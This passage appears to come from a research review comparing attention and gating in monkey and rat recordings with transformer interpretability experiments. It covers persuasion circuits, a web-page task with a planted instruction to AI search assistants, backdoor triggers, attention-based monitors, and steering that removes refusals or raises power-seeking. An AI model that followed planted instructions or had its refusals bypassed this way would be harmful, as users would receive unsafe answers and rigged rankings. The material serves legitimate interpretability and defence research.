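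A second analysis of the MT and collicular recordings seems at first to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Attention improves information flow between neuronal populations without changing the communication subspace*, Srinath, Ruff and Cohen (2021) tried to explain why attention improved monkeys' performance so much when it changed the information in visual areas so little. The monkeys had detected 76.5% of medium-sized changes at the cued location and 51.8% at the uncued location. Using periods when the stimulus stayed the same, they predicted trial-to-trial fluctuations in the superior colliculus from activity in MT, and vice versa.

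Attention improved predictions of each area's activity from the other's. It did not consistently change how well half of an area's neurons predicted the other half. Predictions across areas required a little under two dimensions of activity on average, compared with about four within an area, and attention changed neither number. In separate recordings, attention also improved predictions of MT neurons from V1, although it has only modest effects on V1 neurons. Srinath and colleagues suggest that attention can make communication more effective without altering local representations.

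Ruff and Cohen measured information about the stimulus, while Srinath and colleagues measured fluctuations unrelated to it. Counting dimensions is also a weak test for a change in representation. In the example with two sending neurons, raising the activity of both is a one-dimensional pattern, and so is raising one while lowering the other, but only one of these patterns reaches the receiver.

Srinath and colleagues tried a stronger test by applying models fitted in one attention condition to data from the other. The swapped models were almost as accurate as before within an area but less accurate between areas. The team notes that this drop in accuracy may reflect the limits of linear models and does not prove that the subspace rotated. Still, the paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports, because the evidence shows that the number of dimensions stayed about the same but leaves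 open whether the readout is fixed.

### Ignoring irrelevant evidence

Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained monkeys to judge either the motion or the color of the same display, depending on the context, and to ignore the other feature. Activity in the monkeys' frontal cortex reflected the strength of both features, whichever one mattered. The researchers concluded that the brain had not used early gating, which would have blocked the irrelevant feature before it reached the areas that make the decision. They then trained artificial recurrent networks on the task and, based on how those networks worked, proposed that the frontal cortex itself selects the relevant evidence.

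Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) show in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* why this evidence leaves several mechanisms possible. They trained rats on a version of the task with sound. Each trial had a 1.3-second train of clicks, each from the left or right and high or low in pitch. In one context the rat had to turn toward the side with more clicks, and in the other it had to turn right for mostly high clicks and left for mostly low ones. The team recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats and again found that irrelevant evidence was present there.

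Their mathematics starts from a common model of decision-making, in which accumulated evidence moves the brain's activity along a line of stable states. A click pushes the activity off the line in some direction $\mathbf{i}$. The connections within the frontal area then bring it back to the line, usually at a new point. The distance it has moved along the line is the dot product $\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{i}$, where the selection vector $\mathbf{s}$ depends on the area's internal dynamics. A click should move the decision further when its feature is relevant, and the difference between the two contexts has two parts:

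$$\Delta(\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{i}) = \bar{\mathbf{s}} \cdot \Delta\mathbf{i} + \Delta\mathbf{s} \cdot \bar{\mathbf{i}}$$

The bars mark averages over the two contexts. The first part comes from a change in the input to the frontal area, and the second from a change in how the area responds to the same input. The averages split the interaction equally between the two parts, so it has no separate term. The same convention gave routing a 68% share in the two-source attention head. The first part could reflect a change in either representation or routing, because the input could change if a sensory area represents the click differently or if the pathway from that area transmits it differently.

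The part of the input change that points along the decision line takes effect immediately. The rest of the input change and any change in the selection vector take effect gradually, as the activity settles back onto the line. The team trained 1,000 recurrent networks on the task, and most came to rely on a change in the selection vector, as Mante's network had. But the team could also build networks with any mixture of the mechanisms. All of these performed the task and produced average activity much like the animals', so the earlier recordings were not enough to determine which mechanism the monkeys used.

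Pagan and colleagues ran a better test, using precisely timed clicks to measure how quickly the effect of a click came to depend on context. This speed varied widely between rats, and even between the two features in one rat, although all the rats performed well. It also predicted behavior. In rats where the dependence on context developed slowly, context mattered less for clicks just before the decision, and the neural and behavioral measures had a correlation of −0.73. The test can distinguish fast mechanisms from slow ones, but it doesn't settle where the selection happens because it can't distinguish a slow change in the input from a change in the selection vector.

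The monkey recordings have the same ambiguity. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted two kinds of model to prefrontal activity, one in which the internal dynamics changed with context and one in which the inputs changed slightly. Both kinds fitted the activity equally well.

Some researchers still favor early gating. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* analyzes rat auditory cortex and presents models in which context signals from the frontal cortex change how strongly auditory neurons respond. Barbosa and Ostojic (2022), in *Flexible inter-areal computations through low-rank communication subspaces*, built such a model with two areas. The frontal area sends the context to the auditory area through one subspace, and the auditory area works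 out the decision and sends it back through another. Information about the sound never leaves the auditory area. If brains work like this, a change in representation in one area determines what another area receives.

Pagan and colleagues warn that a weaker input can have a larger effect on the decision than a stronger one. Some researchers test for early gating by looking for a weaker representation of the irrelevant feature in the frontal cortex, which can therefore be misleading. If $\mathbf{s} = (1, 0)$, an input of $(1, 0)$ moves the decision by 1, while an input of $(0.2, 3)$ is about three times as large but moves it by only 0.2.

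### What carries over to transformers

The contrasts in these experiments carry over well to transformers. Comparing trials with the same stimulus but different instructions is like comparing a model's runs on prompts that differ only in a trigger or a short instruction. Ruff and Cohen's swap is like patching only the attention pattern or only the values, but in a transformer researchers can go further and run the rest of the model on the altered activation.

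| Experiment on animals | Nearest test in a transformer | Advantage of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Combine decoder weights from one condition with activity from another | Patch only the pattern or only the values | The swap can change the model's actual response |
| Estimate which V1 directions predict V2 | Find which directions a head's OV circuit reads | The weights give the exact answer |
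| Silence one area and record another | Remove a head's output | Researchers can alter the pattern and leave the values alone |

The comparison in the first row is inexact, because a decoder has one weight for each neuron, while an attention pattern has one weight for each position in the text. The OV circuit, which picks out directions within a vector, is a closer counterpart to a decoder's weights. Neuroscientists debate whether an area's readout stays fixed when an animal changes its attention. In a transformer, we know that the OV circuit stays fixed during a run while the attention pattern can change.

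Each attention head in GPT-2 small has something like its own communication subspace, because its fixed OV circuit reads values from at most 64 directions of the 768-dimensional residual stream. The head does not pass on information outside those directions. If an earlier layer moves the information into them, the head begins to pass it on, even though its attention pattern is unchanged. Patching only the values would then reproduce the change in behavior, while patching only the attention pattern would have no effect.

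Under the definitions used here for transformers, that result would count as represented content, even though the model would have a switch that controls which information gets through. A backdoor trigger could in principle work this way, by altering the vectors at positions the heads already attend to. An experiment that rules out attention routing therefore doesn't rule out gating in general.

Other parts of the comparison do not hold. Brains have no separate query, key and value matrices, so a neuroscientist cannot change which sources an area reads from while holding fixed what it would receive from each. The word "attention" also means different things in the two fields. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* notes that when an animal attends to a stimulus, the neurons representing it typically fire 20–30% more. Biological attention thus changes activity at the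 source, and every area downstream may receive that change. A transformer head's attention weights do not change the source vector, and another head in the same layer can weight that vector differently.

The objection to coherence applies only partly to attention weights. Coherence is a statistical relation between two signals and may have no effect of its own, whereas an attention weight helps determine the head's output. But even a large change in attention may not affect behavior, for example if the head's output lies in directions that later layers do not use. If attention patterns differ between honest and deceptive responses, a patching experiment is therefore still needed to test whether the difference affects behavior.

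Brain areas also influence one another in loops, and in the mouse experiments these influences shifted within a fraction of a second. A transformer computes its layers in a fixed order for each token, so a patch at one layer cannot affect the layers before it. This makes cause and effect much easier to trace, at least until the model's output is fed back to it as input.

Rats that performed equally well used different mechanisms, so two language models that deceive equally often may also do so in different ways. This is a reason for caution about generalizing from any single model. Models that share a training method may well be more alike than rats are, since most of Pagan's trained networks arrived at similar solutions. But those were small recurrent networks learning one task, so they provide little evidence of how much large transformers differ.

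## Experiments that swap attention patterns and values separately

The most direct way to test whether routing or content carries a behavior is to swap a head's attention pattern and its values separately. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) shows that swapping the pattern alone can give a different answer from swapping the head's whole output. It tests looped transformers, which pass their input through the same layers several times, on a record-lookup task. In one run, the model reads the record for C and answers D. In another, the record for C gives E, but the model reads a different record and answers B. Copying the head's whole output from the first run into the second should make the model answer D. Copying only the attention pattern should make the head read the second run's record for C, so the model should answer E, which it gave in neither run. One model answered D after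 80.9% of whole-output swaps and E after 77.8% of pattern-only swaps. For Ouro, another looped model, the figures were 93.8% and 71.1%.

Few studies of harmful or mistaken behavior swap attention patterns and values separately. The most detailed is Sun and colleagues' work on persuasion, which traces how words in a persuasive passage lead to the wrong answer.

### Heads that copy the option they read

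Sun and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 4B on 489 questions. Each question had nine passages promoting the same wrong answer, three each based on logic, credibility and emotion. The clean version of the prompt replaced the passage with a neutral sentence. When a model had answered the clean version correctly, the passages switched it to the promoted answer in 30% (Gemma) to 55% (OLMo) of cases. In a second task, the models picked the best of four web pages for a search query. The persuasive version added an instruction to one page telling AI search assistants to rank it first.

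Sun and colleagues first patched whole heads, moving each head's output from the clean run into the persuaded run. In Llama, patching head 24 of layer 17 (L17H24) raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 percentage points, while the next most effective head raised it by 12.00. The other models also had one or two such heads, and the team calls all of them decision heads. MLPs mattered much less.

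The outputs of head L17H24 fall into four clusters, one for each answer option. When an argument succeeds, the output switches from the correct option's cluster to that of the option the argument promotes. The vectors at the option tokens already form four matching clusters before the head attends to them, and the head's OV circuit maps each one almost exactly onto the corresponding output cluster. The head therefore seems to copy the identity of whichever option it attends to.

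If so, restoring the clean attention pattern should restore most of the correct answers, even with the values from the persuaded run. The table gives the average rise in the correct answer's probability, in percentage points, when the team patched one decision head at a time:

| Model and head | Pattern-only | Whole-head | Pattern-only as share of whole-head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, L17H24 | 42.10 | 47.28 | 89% |
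| Gemma 3 12B, L29H11 | 56.87 | 65.72 | 87% |
| OLMo 2 7B, L18H19 | 27.05 | 36.42 | 74% |
| Qwen3 4B, L24H29 | 19.93 | 28.36 | 70% |
| Qwen3 4B, L24H31 | 28.16 | 36.10 | 78% |

On the web-page task, patching only the attention patterns recovered 83% of the effect of patching whole heads in Gemma and nearly all of it in the other models. This is strong evidence that the decision heads go wrong mainly because they read from the wrong option.

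The percentages in the last column only approximate routing's share. Sun and colleagues compared the pattern-only patch with a whole-head patch but not with a value-only patch, so the 5.18-point gap between the two patches in Llama could come from the values or from the interaction between values and pattern. Single-head figures can also understate the heads' combined effect. Patching the whole outputs of both of Qwen's decision heads at once raised the correct answer's probability by 79.69 points, more than the sum of their separate effects.

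### What redirects the decision heads

To find out why the decision heads read from the wrong option, Sun and colleagues examined the vectors that these heads compare. They found that they could approximate a decision head's attention score for position $j$ as a product of three numbers:

$$\text{score}_j \approx c\,(u_q^\top r_{\text{final}})(u_k^\top r_j)$$

Here $r_{\text{final}}$ and $r_j$ are the residual-stream vectors at the final position and at position $j$, $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fixed directions, and $c$ is a positive constant. The first two factors are the same for every option, and their product was positive on every prompt the team evaluated, so the option with the largest $u_k^\top r_j$ gets the most attention. The team calls this one-dimensional quantity the option-routing feature. The approximation is useful but rough, since on held-out prompts its top three positions overlapped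 with the head's true top three by 64–83% on average, depending on the head and task.

To test whether the feature affects the model's choice, the team removed it from the decision heads' keys and then added eight standard deviations of it at the last token of one option. They marked each of the four options this way in turn, so if the edit had no effect, the model would choose the marked option 25% of the time. On the factual questions, Llama chose the marked option 56% of the time, Gemma 76%, OLMo 88% and Qwen 90%. A random direction had almost no effect. Steering the same option through the values while the attention weights stayed fixed left the rate at exactly 25% in every model.

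The value control shows that this feature acts through the keys. Values still matter, because the OV circuit copies the option's identity along three other directions. If those directions carried no information, attending to the right option would not help.

The team then looked for what sets the option-routing feature. They compared each persuasive passage with a version that replaced the promoted answer's name with a generic phrase, so that "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". They kept only the generic versions that the model still answered correctly. Swapping attention outputs at the option tokens between the two versions had the largest effect several layers before the decision heads, and it changed both the feature and the answer.

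In each model, the team selected eight earlier heads that attend to the passage and influence the answer. When processing the promoted option, these heads give each token of its name in the passage about six times as much attention as the average passage token. Patching all eight heads' outputs from the persuasive run into the anonymized run closed 72% of the gap in the correct answer's probability in Llama, but only 12% in Gemma. Patching in the opposite direction closed 46% in Llama and 63% in Gemma. These patches replace each head's whole output, so they do not separate the effect of the earlier heads' attention from that of their values.

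A further experiment connects the early heads to the decision heads. The team patched the output of an earlier attention layer at the option tokens while keeping the decision heads' attention patterns as they were without the patch, and this removed much of the patch's effect on the answer. They also recorded the attention patterns that such a patch produced and inserted only those patterns into a fresh run, which reproduced much of the effect even though the values came from the fresh run. The redirected attention is therefore necessary and sufficient for a large part of the earlier layers' effect on the answer, at least in this comparison.

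In this circuit, early heads respond to keywords in the passage by writing a signal onto the promoted option's tokens. The decision heads attend to the option with that signal and copy it. The final error is in attention routing, but the signal that redirects attention is represented content, so here too, whether routing or content carries the behavior depends on the layer.

The signal does not depend on the passage naming the promoted answer. When the team replaced names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, Llama gave a wrong answer in 34% of cases, down from 47%, but L17H24 was still the most important head. Restoring how the head divided its attention among the options raised the correct answer's probability by 51.16 points, compared with 55.42 for restoring its whole output.

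Content can redirect attention through queries as well as keys. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) describes heads that help a model find the items in a list that meet a criterion. Moving these heads' query vectors from one prompt to another makes the model more likely to pick the item that meets the first prompt's criterion. The study chose the heads by this causal effect, not by where they attended, and later found that their combined attention focused on the matching items.

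*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds a similar sequence when models agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Early "opinion heads" act before a second group of heads, starting at about layer 17, retrieves the answer. The experiments that identify the two groups patch whole head outputs, so they do not show whether the opinion heads redirect the later heads' attention, as in the persuasion circuit, or change what those heads read.

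### Correcting where the heads look

If misdirected attention causes the errors, correcting only the decision heads' keys should prevent many of them. Sun and colleagues froze each model and trained a small correction to the key of each token the decision head could read:

$$W_K h \;\rightarrow\; W_K h + B A^\top h$$

The matrix $A^\top$ maps the token's vector $h$ to two numbers, and $B$ turns them into a change in the key. The correction applies only when a decision head reads from the final position, where the model produces its answer. The queries, values and other heads keep their original weights.

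| Model | Accuracy under persuasion before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.70% | 75.13% | 21.43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.61% | 79.91% | 12.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48.81% | 90.08% | 41.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.38% | 75.13% | 22.75 |

These results come from questions held out of training. The corrected models kept 95–96% of their original decisions on clean prompts. Reversing the sign of the correction lowered accuracy under persuasion by 31 to 42 points, while training the same kind of correction on randomly chosen heads changed it by less than one point. The correction also worked on types of argument left out of its training. For example, a correction trained only on appeals to credibility and emotion raised Llama's accuracy against logical arguments from 41% to 66%.

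The correction shows that changing where one or two heads attend can undo much of the damage, but the correction also depends on content that remains in the model after persuasion. Linear probes trained on the inputs to the keys distinguished the correct option from the promoted one with 81–90% accuracy on new questions. The probes may have detected which option the passage was promoting, which would not require the model to represent which answer is true.

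On the web-page task, the correction had larger side effects. The models chose the page with the planted instruction 29 to 47 percentage points less often, but they kept only 68–82% of their original choices on ordinary prompts. A search service would be unlikely to accept a defense that changed so many ordinary results.

Decision heads also respond to good evidence. Sun and colleagues used a benchmark of questions that have no clear answer until the prompt supplies another fact. They patched each head's whole output from the run with that fact into the run without it. L17H24 was again the most important head in Llama, and patching it produced the correct answer in 44.6% of 500 cases. Gemma's decision head also ranked first, at 47.4%, but patching Qwen's two heads produced the correct answer in only 6.0% and 1.4% of cases. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever these heads changed what they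 attended to would therefore also raise one when a model correctly changed its answer.

### A task in which the values matter more

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) ran separate swaps on a much simpler task and mostly got the opposite result. They used Pythia-410M, a small open model with 384 heads. The prompt contained 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 copies of A, and then asked the model to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. They measured how much the model's preference between the two words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150 and the number of Cs fell from 150 to 50.

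They searched for small sets of heads that could account for this count effect, then patched the patterns and values of representative heads separately at the final position. They scored each patch by how closely the change it produced, $\Gamma$, matched the full count effect, $\Delta$:

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

A score of 1 means that the patch reproduced the effect exactly, and 0 means that it was no closer than leaving the model alone. The team used four orders of symbols:

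| Order of symbols | Count effect, in logits | Heads patched | Pattern-only match | Value-only match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.239 | One, in layer 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| All Cs first | 1.965 | Three, in layers 13, 19 and 20 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Alternating | 1.659 | Three, in layers 10, 15 and 17 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 3.184 | Three, in layers 14, 17 and 19 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

Values matter more than attention patterns in three of the four orders, including the one with the largest count effect. When all the Cs come first, both patches have a substantial effect, and that of the attention pattern is slightly larger. Even in one small model on one task, whether routing or content matters more can therefore depend on the order of the input.

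Li and colleagues warn that the two scores do not divide the effect into separate parts. When all the Bs come first, patching the whole head reproduces the count effect almost exactly, with a match of 0.974. But given the scores of 0.35 and 0.88, the two partial effects add up to at least 1.23 times the count effect. The interaction between the swaps must therefore be negative, meaning that their effects partly overlap.

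The difference between the two studies probably comes mostly from what changes in the prompt. In the persuasion experiment, the answer options and their order stay the same. Each option's token already identifies that option, so the easiest way to change the model's answer is to make the head attend to a different one. In the counting task, the evidence changes, because many positions that held C now hold B.

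A head that attends equally to all 200 symbols shows why this favors the values. Suppose each B contributes $\beta$ to the model's preference through the head's OV circuit and each C contributes $\gamma$. With $b$ copies of B, the head's output is

$$\frac{b\beta + (200-b)\gamma}{200}$$

Raising $b$ from 50 to 150 changes the output by $(\beta-\gamma)/2$ without changing the attention pattern. Real heads are less regular, but Li and colleagues found that attention was broad across the symbols in the alternating and random orders, where patching only the pattern had the least effect. They also found that attention to the Cs shifted when all the Cs came first.

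Other differences may also contribute. Sun and colleagues studied much larger models trained to follow instructions, and they measured the probability of a correct answer. Li and colleagues measured a preference between two arbitrary words in a model without that training. Li and colleagues also tested a language task in which sixteen short reports support one of two states, such as "valid" or "invalid", and the model has to say which has more support. Removing eight heads selected on the symbol task lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 points for random heads. Because this experiment removed whole heads, it doesn't separate the effect of patterns from that of values. Swapping the two separately on the sixteen reports would show whether values also matter for evidence in ordinary language.

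### Limits of separate swapping

Swapping attention patterns and values separately gives a clear result when the two would lead to different outputs, as in the record-lookup task. Swapping is harder when two prompts have different lengths, because their positions don't line up. On the factual questions, Sun and colleagues patched attention only over the list of answer options. In the experiment that replaced names with descriptions, they also kept the head's total attention to that list the same. That patch tests how the head divides its attention among the options, but not whether it should have given less attention to the passage.

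Many recent models also share keys between heads, so replacing a key can alter several attention patterns at once. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* avoids this by recomputing the scores of one head and leaving the shared keys in place for the other three that use them. The study ranks heads on one set of examples, chooses how many to patch on a second, and tests them on a third.

Sun and colleagues used the same examples to find their decision heads and to measure the effect of patching them. This could exaggerate the effects somewhat, although chance is unlikely to explain the large gap between L17H24 and the next head. The steering and key-correction experiments used new questions, so their results are more convincing on this point.

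The choice of examples is a greater limitation. The team patched only cases in which a passage had switched the model from the correct answer to the promoted one, and in which the model's choice led every other option by at least 10 percentage points both before and after the switch. In Llama, 277 of 1,179 candidate cases met these conditions, and in Gemma only 142 did. The patching results therefore describe clear, successful persuasion and may not apply to cases in which a model wavered or chose some other wrong answer.

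The models also had to answer with a single letter, which suits a mechanism that selects one of four marked positions and copies it. A misleading explanation needs many words, and the model often has no list of options to copy from. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the same circuit would control such an answer.

Being persuaded is also different from pursuing a harmful aim. In the web-page task, the model follows a planted instruction despite being prompted to ignore it. This is closer to a security failure, but the aim still belongs to whoever planted the instruction.

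## Experiments that hold attention fixed while steering a model

Researchers can also change a model's behavior without any misleading text in the prompt, by adding a steering vector to its residual stream. In April 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested whether such a vector works by redirecting attention. They steered refusal while keeping every head's attention pattern as it would have been without the vector, and about nine tenths of the effect remained. This is good evidence about how steering works, but much weaker evidence about behavior a model produces without steering, partly because adding the same vector at every position favors content over routing from the start.

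### Refusal steering with frozen attention

The team steered instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. In each model, they applied the refusal vector at one layer and every token position in the prompt and response. They subtracted it to get answers to 100 harmful prompts and added it to get refusals of 100 harmless ones. A judge model classified responses to the harmful prompts as safe or unsafe. For the harmless prompts, the team searched for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot" in the responses.

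To freeze attention, the researchers ran the model twice for each new token. They saved every head's attention weights from the first run, which had no steering. They then ran the same text with steering, using the saved weights. After this second run, the model chose its next token. They froze the values in the same way. In two further tests, they subtracted the steering vector from the input to every head's value matrix in one and to every MLP in the other. This removed only the vector's direct effect on those parts. The vector could still affect them indirectly, through whatever it had changed in earlier layers.

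The table shows the percentage of prompts that Gemma, Llama and Qwen answered, in that order. The last column shows the average loss of steering effect, in percentage points, across the three models and both kinds of prompt.

| Condition | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts answered | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0, 2, 4 | 99, 100, 99.5 | |
| Steering | 80, 85, 83 | 0, 3, 2 | |
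| Steering, attention frozen | 74, 70, 70 | 3, 14, 7 | 8.83 |
| Steering, values frozen | 6, 25, 33 | 57, 99, 49 | 64.00 |
| Steering, direct effect on values removed | 20, 47, 37 | 35, 89, 19 | 47.00 |
| Steering, direct effect on MLPs removed | 57, 9, 50 | 29, 53, 62 | 45.17 |

Steering normally moves these percentages by 79 to 99 points, so freezing attention reduces the effect by about a tenth. The reduction ranges from 3 points for Gemma on harmless prompts to 15 points for Llama on harmful ones.

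Freezing attention tests whether redirected attention is necessary. The frozen-values test gives some evidence on whether it is sufficient, because attention could change in that test and the vector still reached the MLPs directly. Even so, Gemma answered only 6% of the harmful prompts, and Llama refused almost none of the harmless ones.

The losses from freezing the values and from removing the direct effect on MLPs add up to 109 points, more than steering achieves in total, so they are not separate shares of the effect. They presumably overlap because later MLPs process the heads' output.

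The frozen patterns can also reflect steering indirectly, because they come from an unsteered run on the text that the steered model has written so far. Once a response begins with "I cannot", the saved patterns are those of a model processing a refusal. The experiment therefore removes the changes in attention that the vector causes directly but keeps those that come through the text. The first word of the response avoids this problem because both runs have only the prompt as input.

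A second analysis by Cheng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to steering, and found that about a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect. None of the 100 strongest connections in Gemma led to queries or keys, compared with about 7% of the strongest connections in Llama and 6% in Qwen. Across the three models, 16–32% led to values and 50–56% led to MLPs. Much of the effect therefore goes through components that the team did not examine closely.

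The freezing tests used only vectors made by subtracting average activations. In Gemma and Llama, the team also trained refusal vectors in two other ways. These pointed in rather different directions from the first vector, but the connections they relied on overlapped by roughly 90% or more, so freezing attention would probably have a similarly small effect on them.

### What the heads write under steering

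Because the steering vector is the same for every prompt, each head's OV circuit turns it into the same output every time, apart from its size. Cheng and colleagues call this output the head's steering value vector:

$$\text{svv}_h = W_O W_V\,(\gamma \odot s)$$

Here $s$ is the steering vector, and $\gamma$ is a fixed list of weights from the normalization step before the attention layer. Each weight multiplies the corresponding entry of $s$. The prompt affects only how strongly the head writes this vector.

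The team interpreted these vectors with the logit lens, which multiplies them by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. In Gemma, one head in layer 16 gave high scores to "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", and one in layer 17 to "never" and "malignant". The method worked even when the original steering vector looked meaningless. One of Gemma's trained vectors scored highest on unrelated strings such as "httphttps", but the heads turned it into vectors that gave high scores to words about refusal and harm. The same happened with Llama's vector of average differences.

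Another head in Gemma's layer 17 counteracted the steering. Its top tokens were incoherent, but words about harm appeared when the team reversed the vector's sign. Cheng and colleagues infer that this head removes harm-related concepts while other heads add them.

The lists show words selected from each head's top 20, so they are only suggestive. The test that removed the vector's direct effect on the values gives stronger evidence. It caused a loss of 47.00 points, which is 73% of the loss from freezing the values completely. Most of steering's effect through the values therefore comes from a fixed term that each head adds to its output whatever the prompt contains.

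### Why adding one vector everywhere favors content

The formula for attention suggests that steering of this kind would favor content in almost any model. Suppose a researcher adds the same vector to a head's input at every position. Every query then changes by some vector $a$, every key by $b$ and every value by $c$. Leaving out scaling, the new score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$(q_i + a)\cdot(k_j + b) = q_i\cdot k_j + a\cdot k_j + q_i\cdot b + a\cdot b$$

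For a given query, the last two terms are the same at every position $j$. The softmax ignores a number added to all its inputs, so the change to the keys has no effect on the attention weights. The change to the values passes through whole, because the new weights $A'_{ij}$ sum to one:

$$\sum_j A'_{ij}(v_j + c) = \sum_j A'_{ij} v_j + c$$

Suppose a head reads two positions with scores of 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Raising both scores by 3 does not change the weights. If the values are 0 and 1, the output is 0.12. Adding 4 to both values raises the output to 4.12.

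This argument is based on the formula. Cheng and colleagues expand the attention scores in an appendix but do not draw this conclusion. The algebra is well established. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved it for bias terms, which are constants that some models add to all their queries, keys or values. They also replaced these constants with random numbers in a model that classified sentences as positive or negative. Random key constants left accuracy at 96%, while random query constants lowered it to 70% and random value constants to 49%, about the level of guessing.

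The drop to 70% shows the main exception. The term $a\cdot k_j$ differs between positions, so a change in the queries can redirect attention. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, show that it multiplies the ratio between the weights on positions $j$ and $j'$ by

$$\exp\left(\frac{a\cdot(k_j - k_{j'})}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Normalization is a second exception. Before an attention layer, the model divides the vector at each position by that vector's overall size, so an identical addition ends up larger at some positions than at others. The key scores then shift by unequal amounts, and attention can change. The additions to the values also differ in size, but they cannot cancel one another because they all point the same way and attention weights are positive.

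Many models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. A steering vector added to the residual stream enters before this rotation, so it points in a different direction in each key and can shift attention toward nearer or more distant tokens. Torop and colleagues leave rotary encoding out of their proof but say that minor changes would cover it. The cancellation remains exact for a vector added to the keys after the rotation.

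Finally, the argument applies directly only to the first attention layer after the addition. Later layers receive a shift that earlier heads and MLPs have already altered in different ways at different positions. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured how uniform the shift stays, using vectors they had trained to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one layer after the addition, the shift at each token had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average shift. The similarity then fell gradually but stayed above 0.3. Attention in later layers can therefore change more than the simple formula allows, and the drop from freezing it could have been much larger than 8.83 points.

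Sinii and colleagues also found the values more important than the queries and keys, although they tested this only in the last layer of each model. In the Qwen model, adding the vector after the attention step kept over half of its benefit. Feeding it to the value matrix of one head restored the rest, while feeding it to any single head's queries or keys did little. In Llama 3.1 8B, no single head explained the difference. In both models, a vector trained for use after the attention step worked as well as one added before it, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on redirected attention.

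The cancellation disappears when a change affects only some positions. In the two-position example, raising only the second score by 3 changes its weight from 0.12 to 0.73. The persuasion circuit works this way because the passage leaves its signal on the tokens of one answer option. Adding the refusal vector only to the tokens of the harmful request, then freezing attention again, would show how much of the small loss comes from adding it everywhere.

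### Steering through the queries

Researchers can also steer a model by adding the vector to the queries, which redirects attention. Torop and colleagues compared this with adding vectors to the values in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They computed separate vectors for each head's queries and values and chose the best strength that left at most 3% of responses incoherent. A judge model rated the responses from 1 to 4 on how strongly they showed power-seeking, wealth-seeking or corrigibility. The corrigibility questions were designed to bring out less helpful, honest or harmless behavior, although the term normally means accepting correction.

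| Behavior and model | Unsteered | Queries only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking, Llama | 1.83 | 2.54 | 2.98 | 3.11 |
| Power-seeking, Gemma | 1.62 | 1.73 | 2.57 | 2.70 |
| Wealth-seeking, Llama | 1.71 | 2.05 | 2.43 | 2.47 |
| Wealth-seeking, Gemma | 1.56 | 1.66 | 2.25 | 2.13 |
| Corrigibility, Llama | 1.94 | 3.29 | 2.93 | 3.49 |
| Corrigibility, Gemma | 1.56 | 2.66 | 3.17 | 3.61 |

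Steering the values works better in five of the six rows. Steering the queries works better in the remaining row, corrigibility in Llama, and has some effect in all six. The kind of task also matters. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, steering Llama's queries toward truthfulness raised accuracy from 72.0% to 84.4%, while steering its values raised it to 79.0%. When the model wrote its own answers, steering the queries raised the share that were both true and informative from 46.1% to 65.8%, and steering the values raised it to 83.1%. Torop and colleagues suggest that redirecting attention helps more with multiple choice because the right answer is already in the prompt.

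They also found that vectors added to the queries could be three to eight times as strong as vectors added to the values before the text degraded. A single vector added to a head's input steers both at the same strength, so the values set the limit and the queries are steered much less than they could be. The same may be true of a residual-stream vector, in which case the frozen-attention experiment measured the routing effect of fairly weak steering on the queries.

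In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steered the queries of the same two models that Torop and colleagues used. Steering moved attention away from the tokens a head normally relies on most, which seems at first to contradict Cheng and colleagues. They defined these focus tokens as the smallest set that receives 80% of a head's attention. With a power-seeking vector, the focus tokens lost at least a tenth of the head's total attention in 31% of the cases measured, where each case was one head at one step of the response.

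This loss damages the model's other abilities. In one arithmetic problem, the prompt gave the cost of a pizza delivery as $15, but the steered model replied that it couldn't solve the problem without the cost. At a higher steering strength, the model wrongly claimed that information was missing in 11 of 100 such problems, and its accuracy fell from 75% to 53%.

Luo and colleagues then tried to keep attention unchanged. They removed from each head's steering vector the directions in which the keys vary most across tokens. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect. They conclude that steering the queries works only if it redirects attention.

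But this constraint changes the steering vector itself. Cheng and colleagues left their vector unchanged and replaced the attention weights, so the vector could still act through the values and MLPs. A vector added only to a head's queries can affect that head only through its attention weights. If it is orthogonal to every difference between keys, it adds the same amount to every attention score and the softmax cancels it. Luo and colleagues note that exact invariance removes the effect "by definition". The two results are compatible because the vectors enter the model in different places.

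In the approximate version, very little of the useful part of the vector survived in the remaining directions, a result that does not follow from the algebra. The directions that steer behavior must therefore overlap heavily with those that most distinguish one key from another.

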